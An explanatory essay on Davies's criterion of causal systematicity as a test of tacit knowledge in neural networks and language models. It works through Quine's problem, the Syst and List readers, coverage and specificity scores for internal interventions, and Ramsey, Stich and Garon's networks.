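# Causal systematicity as a test of what a neural network knows

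## What the test asks of a network

A system is causally systematic relative to a pattern in its behaviour when one internal mechanism helps to produce every piece of behaviour that fits the pattern. The philosopher Martin Davies, building on work by Gareth Evans, set out the idea in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990) to say when a system knows a rule that nobody wrote into it. "Connectionist network" is an older name for a neural network, a program of many simple connected units that learns its behaviour from examples. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Céline Budding applied Davies's idea to large language models, the neural networks that produce text in products such as ChatGPT.

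Right answers are weak evidence of how a network produces them. A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" may have a single internal state that represents the tower's location and affects the output whenever the location is relevant. Or it may have hundreds of unconnected associations, one for each wording in its training text. Both could produce identical completions. Davies's definition distinguishes the two cases, and an experimenter can check which one holds by changing something inside the network and observing the outputs.

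### Rules that fit and rules that guide

The problem predates language models. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that speakers of a language know its grammar, even though most cannot state its rules and lack the concepts linguists use to state them. Around 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules describe the same speech equally well. If a speaker represents none of them explicitly, it is unclear what would make one set the speaker's own.

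The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* reproduces Quine's illustration. Boys at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar that draws on the Latin grammarians, while boys at another learn it from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Jespersen. The two grammars generate the same infinite set of well-formed sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides the speech of only half of them.

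Quine could say which grammar guided which boy because he had made up the schools. No such record exists for a child who picked up English at home or a network that learned it from text. More recordings of speech would not show which grammar guides them, since the grammars agree on every sentence. A grammar can also fit what a speaker says without the speaker following any rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, who moves as certain equations of physics describe but need not know them to keep her balance. On the account in the same article, following a rule differs from merely acting in accordance with it because a rule that someone follows is among the causes of what she does, not just a description of it.

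Budding applies the problem to neural networks using the example of a classifier that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its outputs may fit a rule about ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) and a rule about pupils (slitted for cats, round for dogs) equally well. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish the two rules. But further behavioural evidence helps only when the candidate rules disagree about some input, and even then it describes what the network does without identifying the part that produces that behaviour. Budding also recounts a real case that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019, in which an accurate image classifier recognised horses by a watermark that happened to be on every horse picture in the training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so good test scores had hidden the fault.

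### Three grades of knowing where the Eiffel Tower is

Davies placed tacit knowledge between a weaker and a stronger notion of knowing a rule. Budding explains Davies's account with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to ...", with either "Paris" or "Berlin". After training, the network gives the right output every time.

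The weakest grade is conformity. A network conforms to the rule "for prompts about the location of the Eiffel Tower, output 'Paris'" if its outputs match the rule. Anything could produce that match, so conformity doesn't explain why the network gives those outputs.

Explicit knowledge is at the other end. A symbolic system such as Cyc, whose programmers filled its knowledge base by hand, can store the statement "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". When a question requires the statement, the system retrieves it, and the retrieved statement helps cause the answer. A programmer can also read the statement directly in the knowledge base. Neural networks have no such knowledge base, and their individual numerical settings do not generally correspond one-to-one to rules.

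Tacit knowledge requires more than matching outputs. The toy network tacitly knows where the tower is if its causal structure mirrors the fact, so that one internal state helps to produce "Paris" for every prompt about the tower. The network need not store a sentence about the tower, and an observer has to find the state by experiment and interpretation.

Budding notes that we can distinguish tacit from explicit knowledge either by how much work it takes to find the rule or by whether anyone could describe the relevant structure even in principle. A rule of grammar that researchers find in a network with special tools is tacit by the first criterion and explicit by the second. Davies's question about causes is separate from both. A database with a separate entry for every wording of the question about the tower has everything written down, but no single state in it produces the answers to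 all of them.

Philosophers disagree about whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. Evans held that a belief must be usable in many different projects. Someone who believes that the soup contains cyanide may refuse it, warn her friends off it, or serve it to her enemies, depending on what else she wants and believes. A tacitly known rule of grammar, by contrast, is used mostly to form and understand sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies himself listed three differences from ordinary knowledge: the knower has no conscious access to what she tacitly knows, has only a tacit grasp of the concepts in it, and does not combine it in inference with the other things she knows. The test does not depend on whether tacit knowledge is called knowledge, and Budding sets the dispute aside, keeping the term for its causal and explanatory role.

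### Davies's constraints

Davies set three conditions for attributing tacit knowledge. The easiest to meet is semantic description, which requires the system's inputs and outputs to register or represent something, so that one can sort them by meaning. City names and sentences about monuments qualify by convention. Sorting them reveals patterns. For example, all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower concern one fact, and all those about the Brandenburg Gate concern another.

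Causal systematicity is the main condition. In the passage that Budding quotes, Davies considers several input-output transitions that share a pattern, and asks whether some component in the physical system "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". A causal common factor is a single internal state or component that helps to cause every transition of one type. If such a factor explains the transitions that fit a pattern, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern. The toy network would need one factor for the tower and another for the gate. A network that had memorised its examples would have a separate causal path for each prompt, so it would fail the test however good its outputs were. For Davies, the factor need not have a meaning that a person could put into words.

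A network is systematic only relative to a given pattern. For example, every prompt about a Parisian attraction might pass through the same component of a network, whether the prompt concerns the Eiffel Tower or the Sacré Coeur. The network would then be systematic relative to the pattern "attractions in Paris", but this alone would not make it systematic relative to the narrower pattern "the Eiffel Tower".

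The remaining condition, syntactic structure, requires all inputs of a type to share some property, as the network receives them, that fixes how the network processes them. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical properties of an input that determine its effects, not to grammar. In the toy network, one input unit might be active whenever a prompt mentions the tower, however the prompt phrases it. A new prompt that activates the unit would then engage the same factor as the old ones. Without a shared property, nothing guarantees that two prompts with the same meaning take the same path. For this reason, Davies denied that tacit knowledge was possible in networks with distributed representations, where each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

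### The parts of a network

Testing for a common factor requires access to the network's internal workings. A neural network consists of units arranged in successive layers. Each unit holds a number called its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation from the previous layer by the weight of the connection between them, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

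A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and tokens with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, so the prediction after "Tower" can depend on "Eiffel". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer then transforms each vector separately. Researchers looking for facts inside language models have concentrated on the MLP layers. After the last block, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should get the highest probability after "The Eiffel Tower is in".

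An internal variable is any part of this inner state that can take different values, such as a unit, a direction in the space of activations, or a set of weights. An intervention sets such a variable to a chosen value. Changing an activation affects a single run. The experimenter feeds in a prompt, overwrites the activation as the network computes it, and reads the output. This is a way to find out what a state contributes to processing that the network already does. Changing a weight affects every later prompt that makes use of that weight, so one change can be tested on thousands of prompts. But the new weights may build a path that the original network did not have, so an edit that works is weaker evidence about how the network produced its outputs before the edit.

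### The prediction

Davies and Evans both saw that interventions could answer Quine, because two systems with the same behaviour can respond differently to the same internal change. According to Budding, if some factor carries the information about the capital of France and an intervention makes it carry "Berlin", then all outputs that refer to the capital of France should change, but the model should not start giving Berlin as the capital of every country.

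This can be put exactly. Let *D* be the dependent set of a fact, meaning all the inputs whose right output depends on it, and let *V* be the internal variable that supposedly carries the fact. Set *V* to a new value *v* that stands for a different fact, such as the tower's being in Berlin. Two fractions then describe the result:

- coverage = (inputs in *D* whose output becomes what *v* implies) / (all inputs in *D*)
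- specificity = (inputs outside *D* whose output stays the same) / (all inputs outside *D*)

The strict test requires both to equal 1. Researchers who edit facts in language models call coverage "generalisation".

Suppose the toy network receives twelve prompts, five about the Eiffel Tower, three about the Sacré Coeur and four about the Brandenburg Gate. *D* contains the five about the tower, and the intervention is meant to make the network place the tower in Berlin. The scores depend on what *V* really is.

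| What *V* is | Coverage | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A common factor for the tower | 5/5 | 7/7 |
| The path for one memorised prompt | 1/5 | 7/7 |
| A common factor for all Parisian attractions | 5/5 | 4/7 |

Specificity alone would make the memorised prompt look perfect, while coverage alone would not show that the Sacré Coeur had also moved to Berlin. The specificity score also depends on which inputs outside *D* are tested. If the experimenter had left out the Sacré Coeur and tried only the Brandenburg Gate, specificity in the third row would have been 4/4.

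Coverage counts an output only if it changes to what the new value implies. Damaging the part of the network that handles the tower would change all five outputs, but the score would still be zero if the new outputs were gibberish. The experimenter must therefore decide in advance what each value of *V* stands for, and must also decide which inputs belong to *D*. Rewordings of a question clearly belong. It is harder to decide whether to include questions whose answers follow from the tower's location, and a network can score well or badly depending on that choice.

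A network can also pass the test trivially if there is no limit on the size of *V*. An experimenter could take *V* to be all the weights and swap in those of another network that differs only in placing the tower in Berlin. Coverage and specificity would both be 1, regardless of the network's internal structure. The five separate paths of a memorising network would also pass if they were bundled together as one variable. Davies's definition requires a *common* factor, so a bundle does not count if each of its parts is used for only some of the inputs in *D*.

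A low score shows only that this *V* is not a common factor for the fact, and another variable may be. Budding notes that networks are often redundant, with several layers doing similar work. A second copy of the information may therefore keep an output at "Paris" after the experimenter has changed the first.

*D* and everything outside it are too large to test in full, so researchers can only estimate the fractions from samples. These fractions also fall between 0 and 1, whereas Davies's definition gives a yes or no. Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of rules, causal systematicity, and the language of thought*, found it counterintuitive that Davies's criterion puts networks with distributed representations in the same class as look-up tables. Graded scores ease that worry somewhat, because changing one entry of a look-up table alters one output, whereas a change to a network might carry over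 to most of *D* without reaching all of it. But researchers then have to decide how high a score is enough. Budding accepts high but imperfect scores from fact-editing experiments as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge, though Davies's definition, as she quotes it, applies to every transition that fits the pattern and sets no lower threshold.

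## Two readers of the same 125 letter strings

In 2015 Davies described two imaginary readers, Syst and List, whose scores anyone can work out by hand. Both pronounce the same 125 three-letter strings in the same way. Each position has five possible letters (5 × 5 × 5 = 125). The exact letters do not matter, but suppose that the first is B, D, F, K or M, the second is a vowel, and the third is G, N, P, S or T.

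Syst uses 15 rules, one for the sound of each letter. To read BAT, he applies the rules for initial B, for A and for final T, and runs the three sounds together. List has memorised all 125 pronunciations and looks up BAT as a whole. Both readers conform to all 15 rules, so no reading test on these strings could distinguish them. But only Syst has an internal state that helps produce the first sound of every string beginning with B.

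### Changing a rule, changing an entry

Let *V* be Syst's rule for initial B. The dependent set *D* is the 25 strings that begin with B. If an experimenter changes the rule so that it gives the sound "p", Syst will read BAT as "pat", BEN as "pen" and BIG as "pig". He doesn't use the rule for the other 100 strings, so he reads them as before. Coverage is 25/25 and specificity is 100/100. Only the first sound of each B string changes, because the rules for the vowel and the final consonant have not changed.

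If the experimenter changes List's entry for BAT to "pat", List still reads BEN and BIG correctly. Specificity is again 100/100, but coverage is 1/25, or 4%.

Damage also affects the two readers differently. If Syst loses the rules for initial B and for A, he has trouble with the 25 strings that begin with B and the 25 that have A in the middle. Five strings belong to both groups, so 45 are affected in total. He loses only the first sound of 20 strings, only the vowel of another 20, and both sounds of the remaining five. The other 80 strings are unaffected. If List loses two entries, he loses two whole strings. It would take 45 separate losses to affect the same 45 strings, and nothing in the way he reads makes those 45 more likely to be lost together than any other 45.

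### A reader who does both

A third reader might memorise the 50 most common strings and use rules for the other 75. Suppose ten of the memorised strings begin with B. If an experimenter changes this reader's rule for initial B, the reader will read the other 15 B strings differently but the ten memorised ones as before. Coverage is then 15/25, or 60%, while specificity is still perfect. In general, coverage is (25 − *k*)/25 for a reader who has memorised *k* of the B strings.

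The score can vary widely from letter to letter. If 20 of the memorised strings begin with M and none begins with K, the rule for M covers 20% of the strings that begin with M, and the rule for K covers 100% of those that begin with K. Calling such a reader 60% systematic based on one letter would be misleading. He is fully systematic relative to the pattern "uncommon strings that begin with B" but has no common factor for the wider pattern "strings that begin with B".

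The choice of test strings matters just as much. Changing the rule alters none of the common B strings and all of the uncommon ones, so an experimenter who tried only one kind would miss the difference. With 25 strings, she can try every one and see where the split falls. If she tests a sample instead, it needs to include both kinds.

The mixed reader also shows why changing a state can reveal more than deleting it. Suppose he first checks his memory and uses the rules only when he finds no entry. If the experimenter deletes the entry for BAT, he uses the rules and still says "bat", so the deletion doesn't reveal that he had been relying on the entry. Changing the entry to "pat" does reveal this, because he then says "pat".

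### Evans's hundred sentences

Davies adapted his readers from an example that Evans published in 1981. To explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before, philosophers of language proposed to write a theory of meaning, a finite set of axioms from which one can derive the meaning of every sentence in a language. Evans asked what it would take for a speaker to know one such theory rather than another with the same consequences.

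He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "John is bald" or "Harry is happy", so the language has 100 sentences. At least three theories give the right meaning for all of them:

| Theory | What the axioms cover | Sentences affected by revising one axiom |
|---|---|---|
| 100 axioms | One sentence each | 1 |
| 20 axioms | Ten names; ten predicates, each with instructions for combining it with a name | 10 |
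| 21 axioms | Ten names; ten predicates; one general rule for combining them | 10, or all 100 for the combining rule |

In the 21-axiom theory, one axiom specifies the person "John" names, another specifies which things satisfy "is bald", and the combining rule makes a sentence true if the thing named satisfies the predicate. The 20-axiom theory has no combining rule, so its axiom for "is bald" specifies that a name followed by "is bald" makes a true sentence if the thing named is bald. A speaker who understands all 100 sentences conforms to all three theories, a small-scale example of Quine's problem.

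Evans answered that tacit knowledge of a theory is a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. Someone who tacitly knows what "John" refers to is disposed to judge, for any predicate she understands, that "John" followed by that predicate is true if John has the property the predicate expresses. But a speaker who has memorised all 100 sentences would make the same judgements. The chapter *Interpreting Images* (Open Book Publishers) explains that Evans therefore required "full-blooded" dispositions, in which a single state is part of the causal explanation of all the judgements.

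Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, quotes Evans as counting 20 of these states in a speaker who knows the theory. Two states help to explain her response to each sentence, and each state helps to explain her responses to ten sentences. The states are therefore causal common factors, though Evans doesn't use that term. Syst has the same kind of structure, since it uses three rules for each string and each rule for 25 strings.

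### What learning and forgetting reveal

Evans could not directly change one of these states in a speaker, so he looked for evidence of them in how people gain and lose words. According to Wright, Evans thought two findings would favour a theory with separate axioms for names and predicates over the list of 100. The first is that speakers who had met a name and a predicate in different sentences would understand the two together without further teaching. The second is that speakers who stopped understanding a sentence through forgetfulness, disease or injury would tend to stop understanding the other sentences that shared a word with it.

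Someone who learns rules can need far fewer examples than someone who memorises each case. Ten sentences can include all 20 words of Evans's language, so a speaker who learned the words from those ten could understand the other 90. For the letter strings, five examples can include all 15 letters. Syst could learn his rules from them and read the remaining 120 strings unaided, while List would have to learn all 125. Still, success on a new string is evidence only about how the learner read it the first time. He could work out BAT by rule, memorise the result and look it up from then on. After reading every string once, he would have all 125 memorised, as List does.

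Patterns of loss concern the system as it is now, and they would be strong evidence if List lost entries at random. The chance that 25 random losses would be exactly the strings containing some one letter is roughly 1 in 10²⁵. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, describes the general form of this evidence, in which someone who gives up one belief that depends on a tacit premise also gives up the others. But List's losses need not be random, and in 1987 Davies described a speaker whose losses fall into exactly the right groups for the wrong reason.

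### A memory with plumbing

Davies was testing his own definition of tacit knowledge, which *Interpreting Images* sets out. Sometimes the axioms behind a set of sentences also fix the meaning of another sentence. In the 20-axiom theory, for example, the axioms for "Harry is bald" and "John is happy" also fix the meaning of "Harry is happy". On Davies's definition, a speaker tacitly knows the theory if, in every such case, the states that explain her judgements about the original sentences are together enough to explain her judgement about the other one.

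The imagined speaker has 100 compartments in his brain, each holding the meaning of one sentence. He is another List, and intuitively he knows only the 100-axiom theory. By coincidence, the compartments form a ten-by-ten grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns. If the flow through Harry's row stops, the speaker loses all ten sentences about Harry, and if the flow through the "is happy" column stops, he loses all ten with that predicate.

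He also satisfies the definition. The states that explain why he understands "Harry is bald" and "John is happy" include an open row for Harry and an open column for "is happy", which are enough for him to keep understanding "Harry is happy". So the definition implies that he tacitly knows the 20-axiom theory, even though he has a separate record for every sentence.

Davies's remedy was to add a condition about revision. If the speaker revises his judgement about what one sentence means, the same states must explain corresponding revisions to his judgements about related sentences. The speaker with the grid fails this condition because he can change what he takes "Harry is happy" to mean by changing one compartment, while the other 99 stay the same. No adjustment to the nutrients would make all ten sentences about Harry be about someone else.

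The same is true of List if his 125 entries form a cube with one layer for each first letter. Cutting off the nutrient supply to the B layer would stop him from reading the 25 strings that begin with B and no others, but it could not make him read them with a "p" instead. The nutrient supply therefore scores 0/25 for coverage, although it would get full marks on a test that counted any disruption as success.

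The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) asks why someone could not invent a similar story to defeat the revision condition. Such a story is easy to construct. Suppose that whenever List changes the first sound of one B entry, a copying process makes the same change to the other 24. His revisions would then spread exactly as Syst's do, even though he would still look up each string separately. The post also objects that Davies gave no full account of what makes a state carry information rather than simply have effects.

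An experimenter can expose the copying by changing List's entry for BAT while List is reading, before any copying can take place. Only BAT will then change. Syst has no separate entry for BAT to change. A common factor has to act when the reader produces the output, so a revision that spreads beforehand is weaker evidence than a change made during the reading.

### A five per cent difference

The subtitle of Davies's 1987 paper, "can a 5% difference matter?", refers to the difference between a theory with 20 axioms and one with 21. His definition in terms of sufficient states cannot distinguish the two theories, because both make the same predictions about which sentences a speaker can understand if she understands certain others. For example, both predict that a speaker who can understand "Harry is bald" and "John is happy" can also understand "Harry is happy" and "John is bald".

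According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Davies used patterns of revision to tell the theories apart. Suppose a speaker comes to treat every sentence as the denial of what it used to mean, so that "John is bald" now means that John is not bald. Under the 21-axiom theory, she has a separate state for the combining rule, and one change to it is enough to reverse all 100 sentences. Under the 20-axiom theory, she has no such state and must change all ten predicate states, with each change reversing ten sentences. Only under the 21-axiom theory, then, can a single revision carry over from "John is bald" to "Harry is happy", which share neither a name nor a predicate.

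The same question arises for Syst, who needs some way to join his three sounds in order. If a single mechanism does this for every string, an experimenter could reverse it and make him read BAT as "tab", KEN as "nek" and so on for all 125 strings. That mechanism would be a common factor for reading in general but not for initial B, since changing it would also change how he reads the 100 strings that don't begin with B.

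### Calling 25 entries one variable

The scores so far depend on changing List's memory one entry at a time. But an experimenter could treat List's 25 entries for B strings as a single variable, the "B block", and make them all begin with "p". Coverage would then be 25/25 and specificity 100/100, the same as for Syst. List would pass the test if such bundles counted as common factors.

The difference appears when the experimenter changes only part of the variable. In *D*, she can change the part of the B block that holds BAT without affecting BEN or BIG, because each part affects only one string. The change to "p" was uniform only because she chose the same new value for all 25 entries. If each entry can begin with any of five sounds, the block has 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) possible combinations of first sounds, and only five of them make all 25 strings begin alike. Syst's rule has just five settings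 for the same five sounds, and each one treats all 25 strings alike.

A common factor can have parts. The sounds "b" and "p" differ mainly in voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, while "b" and "d" differ in where the mouth closes. Syst's rule might therefore consist of one state for voicing and another for the position of the mouth. Changing only the voicing would turn "b" into "p" in all 25 strings, and changing only the position would turn "b" into "d" in all 25, so each part affects the whole of *D*.

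This makes the rule against bundles exact. A variable *V* is a common factor for *D* only if each independently changeable part of *V* that affects any output in *D* affects every output in *D*. Syst's rule meets this condition, but the B block does not. The mixed reader cannot meet the condition by bundling his rule with his ten memorised B strings. The bundle has perfect coverage, but the rule affects 15 of the strings and each memorised entry affects only one. Mathematicians have stated precisely why such a limit is needed for neural networks.

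The rules must still be separate from one another. Heal gives the example of a person who carries a spare heart and unknowingly experiments on it to predict how other people's hearts will behave. The size of the heart, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each contribute to the predictions. If an illness changed one of these features, a whole class of predictions would change and the rest would stay the same. Heal argues that, on Davies's account, this person has a tacit theory of the heart, because each feature plays the role of one axiom. The features can change independently of one another, as Syst's rules for B and A can, and each underlies a whole class of predictions.

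The condition on parts makes the test more work, because the experimenter must look for parts that serve only some of the inputs. Failing to find any does not prove there are none.

### Wright's doubts

A year before Davies published his revision condition, Wright questioned whether Evans had given any reason to prefer a theory about words to a list of sentences. A theorist could keep the 100-axiom list and add causal claims, such as that a single brain state helps explain the speaker's grasp of every sentence containing "John". The expanded list would account for the same patterns of learning and loss. On Wright's view, the causal evidence doesn't require a further axiom about what "John" refers to.

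Wright also noticed that Evans had counted 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. Evans's dispositions for names and predicates already include the ability to combine them, so no separate state corresponds to the combining rule, although the theory could derive nothing without it. Evans also defined the dispositions in terms of each other, so one can't understand what it is to know a name without already understanding what it is to know a predicate, and vice versa. Wright allowed that this reflects something true about how words work, but he wanted to specify what a disposition does without presupposing another of the same kind.

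Davies's 1987 definition avoids the circle because it refers only to whole sentences and the states behind judgements about them, so it doesn't have to define knowledge of a name in terms of knowledge of a predicate. His use of revision also gives the combining rule a separate role, since revising that rule would affect sentences with no words in common.

Wright's doubt about the need for axioms is harder to answer. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports the philosopher Alexander Miller's reply that a theory which has to deliver the right meanings is a theory of meaning whatever its axioms look like. Revision gives some support to this reply. If one state lies behind all 25 B strings, they should fail together, as they would if List's nutrients ran out. But to predict that they will all begin with "p" after a certain change, the theorist must also specify which sound each value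 of the state produces, and she has then written down Syst's rule for initial B under another name. The experimenter should observe the same thing whether or not the resulting theory is called semantic.

Wright proposed an alternative to Evans's dispositions. He compared the theorist of meaning to someone explaining how pigeons find their way home. That person could first write a program that guides a device home using what it senses, and then investigate how the pigeon's body carries out such a program. Wright saw no reason to assume in advance that each axiom of the program corresponds to one physical state. A reader built on this plan might handle the 15 letters through states that each serve several rules. An experimenter would then find no single state she could change to make it read every initial B as "p" without affecting the other 100 strings.

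## Davies's network with distributed representations

Syst and List keep their rules or entries in separate places, so an experimenter can change one at a time. A neural network that learns from examples usually has no such separate places. In papers from 1989 and 1990, Davies argued that such a network has at most approximate tacit knowledge of a rule. He imagined a network that assigns meanings to simple sentences like those in Evans's language of ten names and ten predicates.

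### Ten sentences with no property in common

To know tacitly what "is bald" means, the network needs one causal common factor for all ten sentences that contain the predicate. For one factor to act in all ten cases, the ten inputs must share a property that engages it. Davies argued that with distributed representations they share none, because the pattern of activation for "is bald" is different after "John" than after "Harry". Different patterns send activation through different connections, so the sets of weights that produce the ten outputs overlap, but no single set produces all of them. The network therefore has no common factor for the predicate, even if it gives every sentence the right meaning.

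The premise about patterns comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In his example, subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a representation of coffee as it is in a cup, a hot brown liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction for a can of coffee would leave something more like dry grounds. In a symbolic system, as Budding explains, the symbol for coffee is the same in every context, but in a network the patterns for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" are likely to differ. Smolensky calls this move from whole symbols to finer-grained patterns the "dimension shift".

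A small example shows what overlap does to the scores. Suppose six units represent "is bald", and three of them are active in any one sentence:

| Sentence | Active units |
|---|---|
| John is bald | 1, 2, 3 |
| Harry is bald | 2, 3, 4 |
| Mary is bald | 3, 4, 5 |
| Ann is bald | 4, 5, 6 |

Each sentence shares two units with the next, but the first and last sentences share none. An experimenter who changes the weights on the connections leaving one unit can achieve coverage of at most 3/4, by choosing unit 3 or unit 4, each of which is active in three of the four sentences. If unit 3 is also active in some sentences with "is happy", the change may affect those too, which would lower specificity. Coverage and specificity scores are one way to understand Davies's "approximately".

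Davies saw implications beyond grammar. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), he argued that connectionist models of the mind are in prima facie tension with our ordinary conception of ourselves as thinkers. He also discussed whether these models might lead to eliminativism, the view that beliefs, as we ordinarily conceive of them, do not exist.

### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

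In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used a network they had built to argue from connectionism to eliminativism. Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995) calls theirs the most widely debated argument of this kind.

Ramsey and colleagues' Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units (units between input and output) and one output unit. It receives each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros. The first eight digits stand for an animal and the last eight for something the animal might have. They trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

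They argued that ordinary psychology treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. For example, Henry can forget that his car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. Separate beliefs can also lead to the same conclusion. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. A butler tells him that he spent the night at the hotel and came back on the train. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on either belief or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which he used.

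Ramsey and colleagues found nothing in Network A that could serve as one such belief. Each output depends on many weights, and each weight contributes to the outputs for many propositions. They then trained a Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, beliefs do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They took no position on whether human memory works this way.

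Davies was concerned with coverage, and required every part of a common factor to affect all of the dependent set. Ramsey and colleagues are concerned with specificity, and in effect require that no part affect anything outside that set. Each proposition in Network A has only one wording, so the dependent set for "Dogs have fur" contains a single input, and any change that turns its output from true to false has a coverage of 1/1. Their argument therefore depends on whether the other 15 outputs stay the same. Syst's rule for initial B meets both requirements.

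The input codes confirm Ramsey and colleagues' claim that no weight in Network A serves "Dogs have fur" alone. An input unit whose digit is 0 is inactive, so the weights leading from it have no effect. Every input unit that is active in training is active for at least five of the 16 propositions, and even the two that are active only for dogs are active for six. The weights that don't lead from input units play a part in all 16.

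In Network B, by contrast, the code for "have eggs" begins with 11, while the code for every other predicate begins with 00. Two input units are therefore active only for the added proposition, and eight weights connect them to the four hidden units. An experimenter could set those eight weights so that the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "Fish have fleas", which the network classifies as false. The output for "Fish have eggs" would fall below 0.1 and the other 16 outputs would not change, so coverage would be 1/1 and specificity 16/16.

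Ramsey and colleagues called it "quite senseless" to ask which features of Network B encode the added proposition. That claim is too strong for their own example. But the eight weights are not a separate belief about fish, because they would also affect the output for "Dogs have eggs". They are more like one of Evans's axioms for a predicate. Editing the weights would also not show that they carried the information beforehand.

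### Hidden order

Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that their networks might store propositions separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the right addresses could still erase that sentence without affecting the others. They conceded that a network might contain a similar hidden arrangement and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that one was likely. An intervention on Network B could provide such evidence.

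Other critics looked for beliefs in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition produces its own set of values. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these values exist only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas a belief lasts even when nobody is thinking about it, as most people's belief that kangaroos are marsupials does. The critics could say instead that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce those values. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the dispositions for different propositions are inseparable, so one could not be active while another was inactive, whereas Clouseau's belief about the hotel can be active without his belief about the train.

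How long a state lasts matters to whether it is a belief, but not to Davies's test, which only requires a common factor to act when the system produces the output. A brief pattern of hidden activation could therefore be a common factor. But if each proposition had its own pattern, and the patterns had nothing in common, they would be more like List's entries than Syst's rules.

Network A does more than store entries, however. Its training set included "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs". When Ramsey and colleagues tested the network, it correctly treated "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. A look-up table with 16 entries would have had no output for either.

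Cases like this led Schröder to object that Davies's criterion groups distributed networks with look-up tables. Neither has a common factor in Davies's sense, but the network, unlike a look-up table, uses the same weights for many inputs. Schröder proposed a modified criterion, which he connected with the idea that several dispositions can have the same categorical base, or underlying physical structure. For example, the free electrons in a copper wire explain why it conducts both electricity and heat. Similarly, one set of weights could underlie a network's dispositions to respond to all ten sentences containing "is bald", even if no part of that set corresponded to the rule for "is bald". Schröder therefore allowed that a rule might be psychologically real without being a cause in its own right.

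A shared base separates networks from look-up tables, but by itself it gives little guidance about what an intervention should change. All 16 outputs of Network A depend on the same hidden-to-output weights, so the fact that these weights are shared does not distinguish the propositions about dogs from those about fish.

### Letters that share an input unit

Models of reading aloud offer some evidence about whether inputs need a shared property. Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, used Davies's 1990 paper to compare two of them. Seidenberg and McClelland's 1989 model represented a word by overlapping groups of three letters, so the B in BAT and the B in BEN did not have to activate the same input units. The network learned its training words but, by a strict measure, was very poor at pronouncing made-up words.

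Plaut and McClelland's revised 1993 network did well on both real and made-up words after training on essentially the same vocabulary. Each of its input units stood for one grapheme (a letter or group of letters that spells a single sound) in one position. BAT and BEN therefore activated the same unit for B, as Davies's condition requires.

The revised network also had new connections that let it settle into stable patterns, and Plaut and McClelland credited these for the improvement. Andrews thought it equally plausible that the new input code explained all of it. She noted that nobody had systematically compared different codes while keeping the rest of a network the same. The improvement is at least consistent with Davies's view that shared input properties support systematic processing. But it was an improvement in handling new words, and changing the internal state for B would be a more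 direct test.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, showed that some networks can generalise to features absent from their training data. They used convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the input. One task was the identity function, in which the correct output is a copy of the input. Suppose every training string ends in 0. In a standard network, the weights from the last input unit get no training, because that unit is never active. A convolutional network can use the weights it has learned at other positions. The common factor is then the reused set of weights, so training and test strings need not activate the same input units. Transformers also reuse weights, since each MLP layer applies the same weights at every position in the text.

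### Is nearness enough?

Budding accepts Davies's other two conditions but replaces the demand for an identical shared property with a weaker requirement. Inputs with similar meanings only need to lie close together in vector space, so that the network tends to process them similarly. According to Budding, the embedding layer arranges them this way, acting as "a kind of *semantic categorizer*".

The strict condition sometimes holds in networks with distributed representations too. In a standard transformer, the embedding layer gives "coffee" the same vector in every sentence, apart from any information about its position. The differences between contexts that Smolensky described appear only after attention layers add information from other words. So two prompts that contain "Eiffel Tower" share an exact property at the start. A prompt about "the Iron Lady of Paris" lacks those words, so the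 network has to connect it with the others in later layers, where nearness between vectors matters most.

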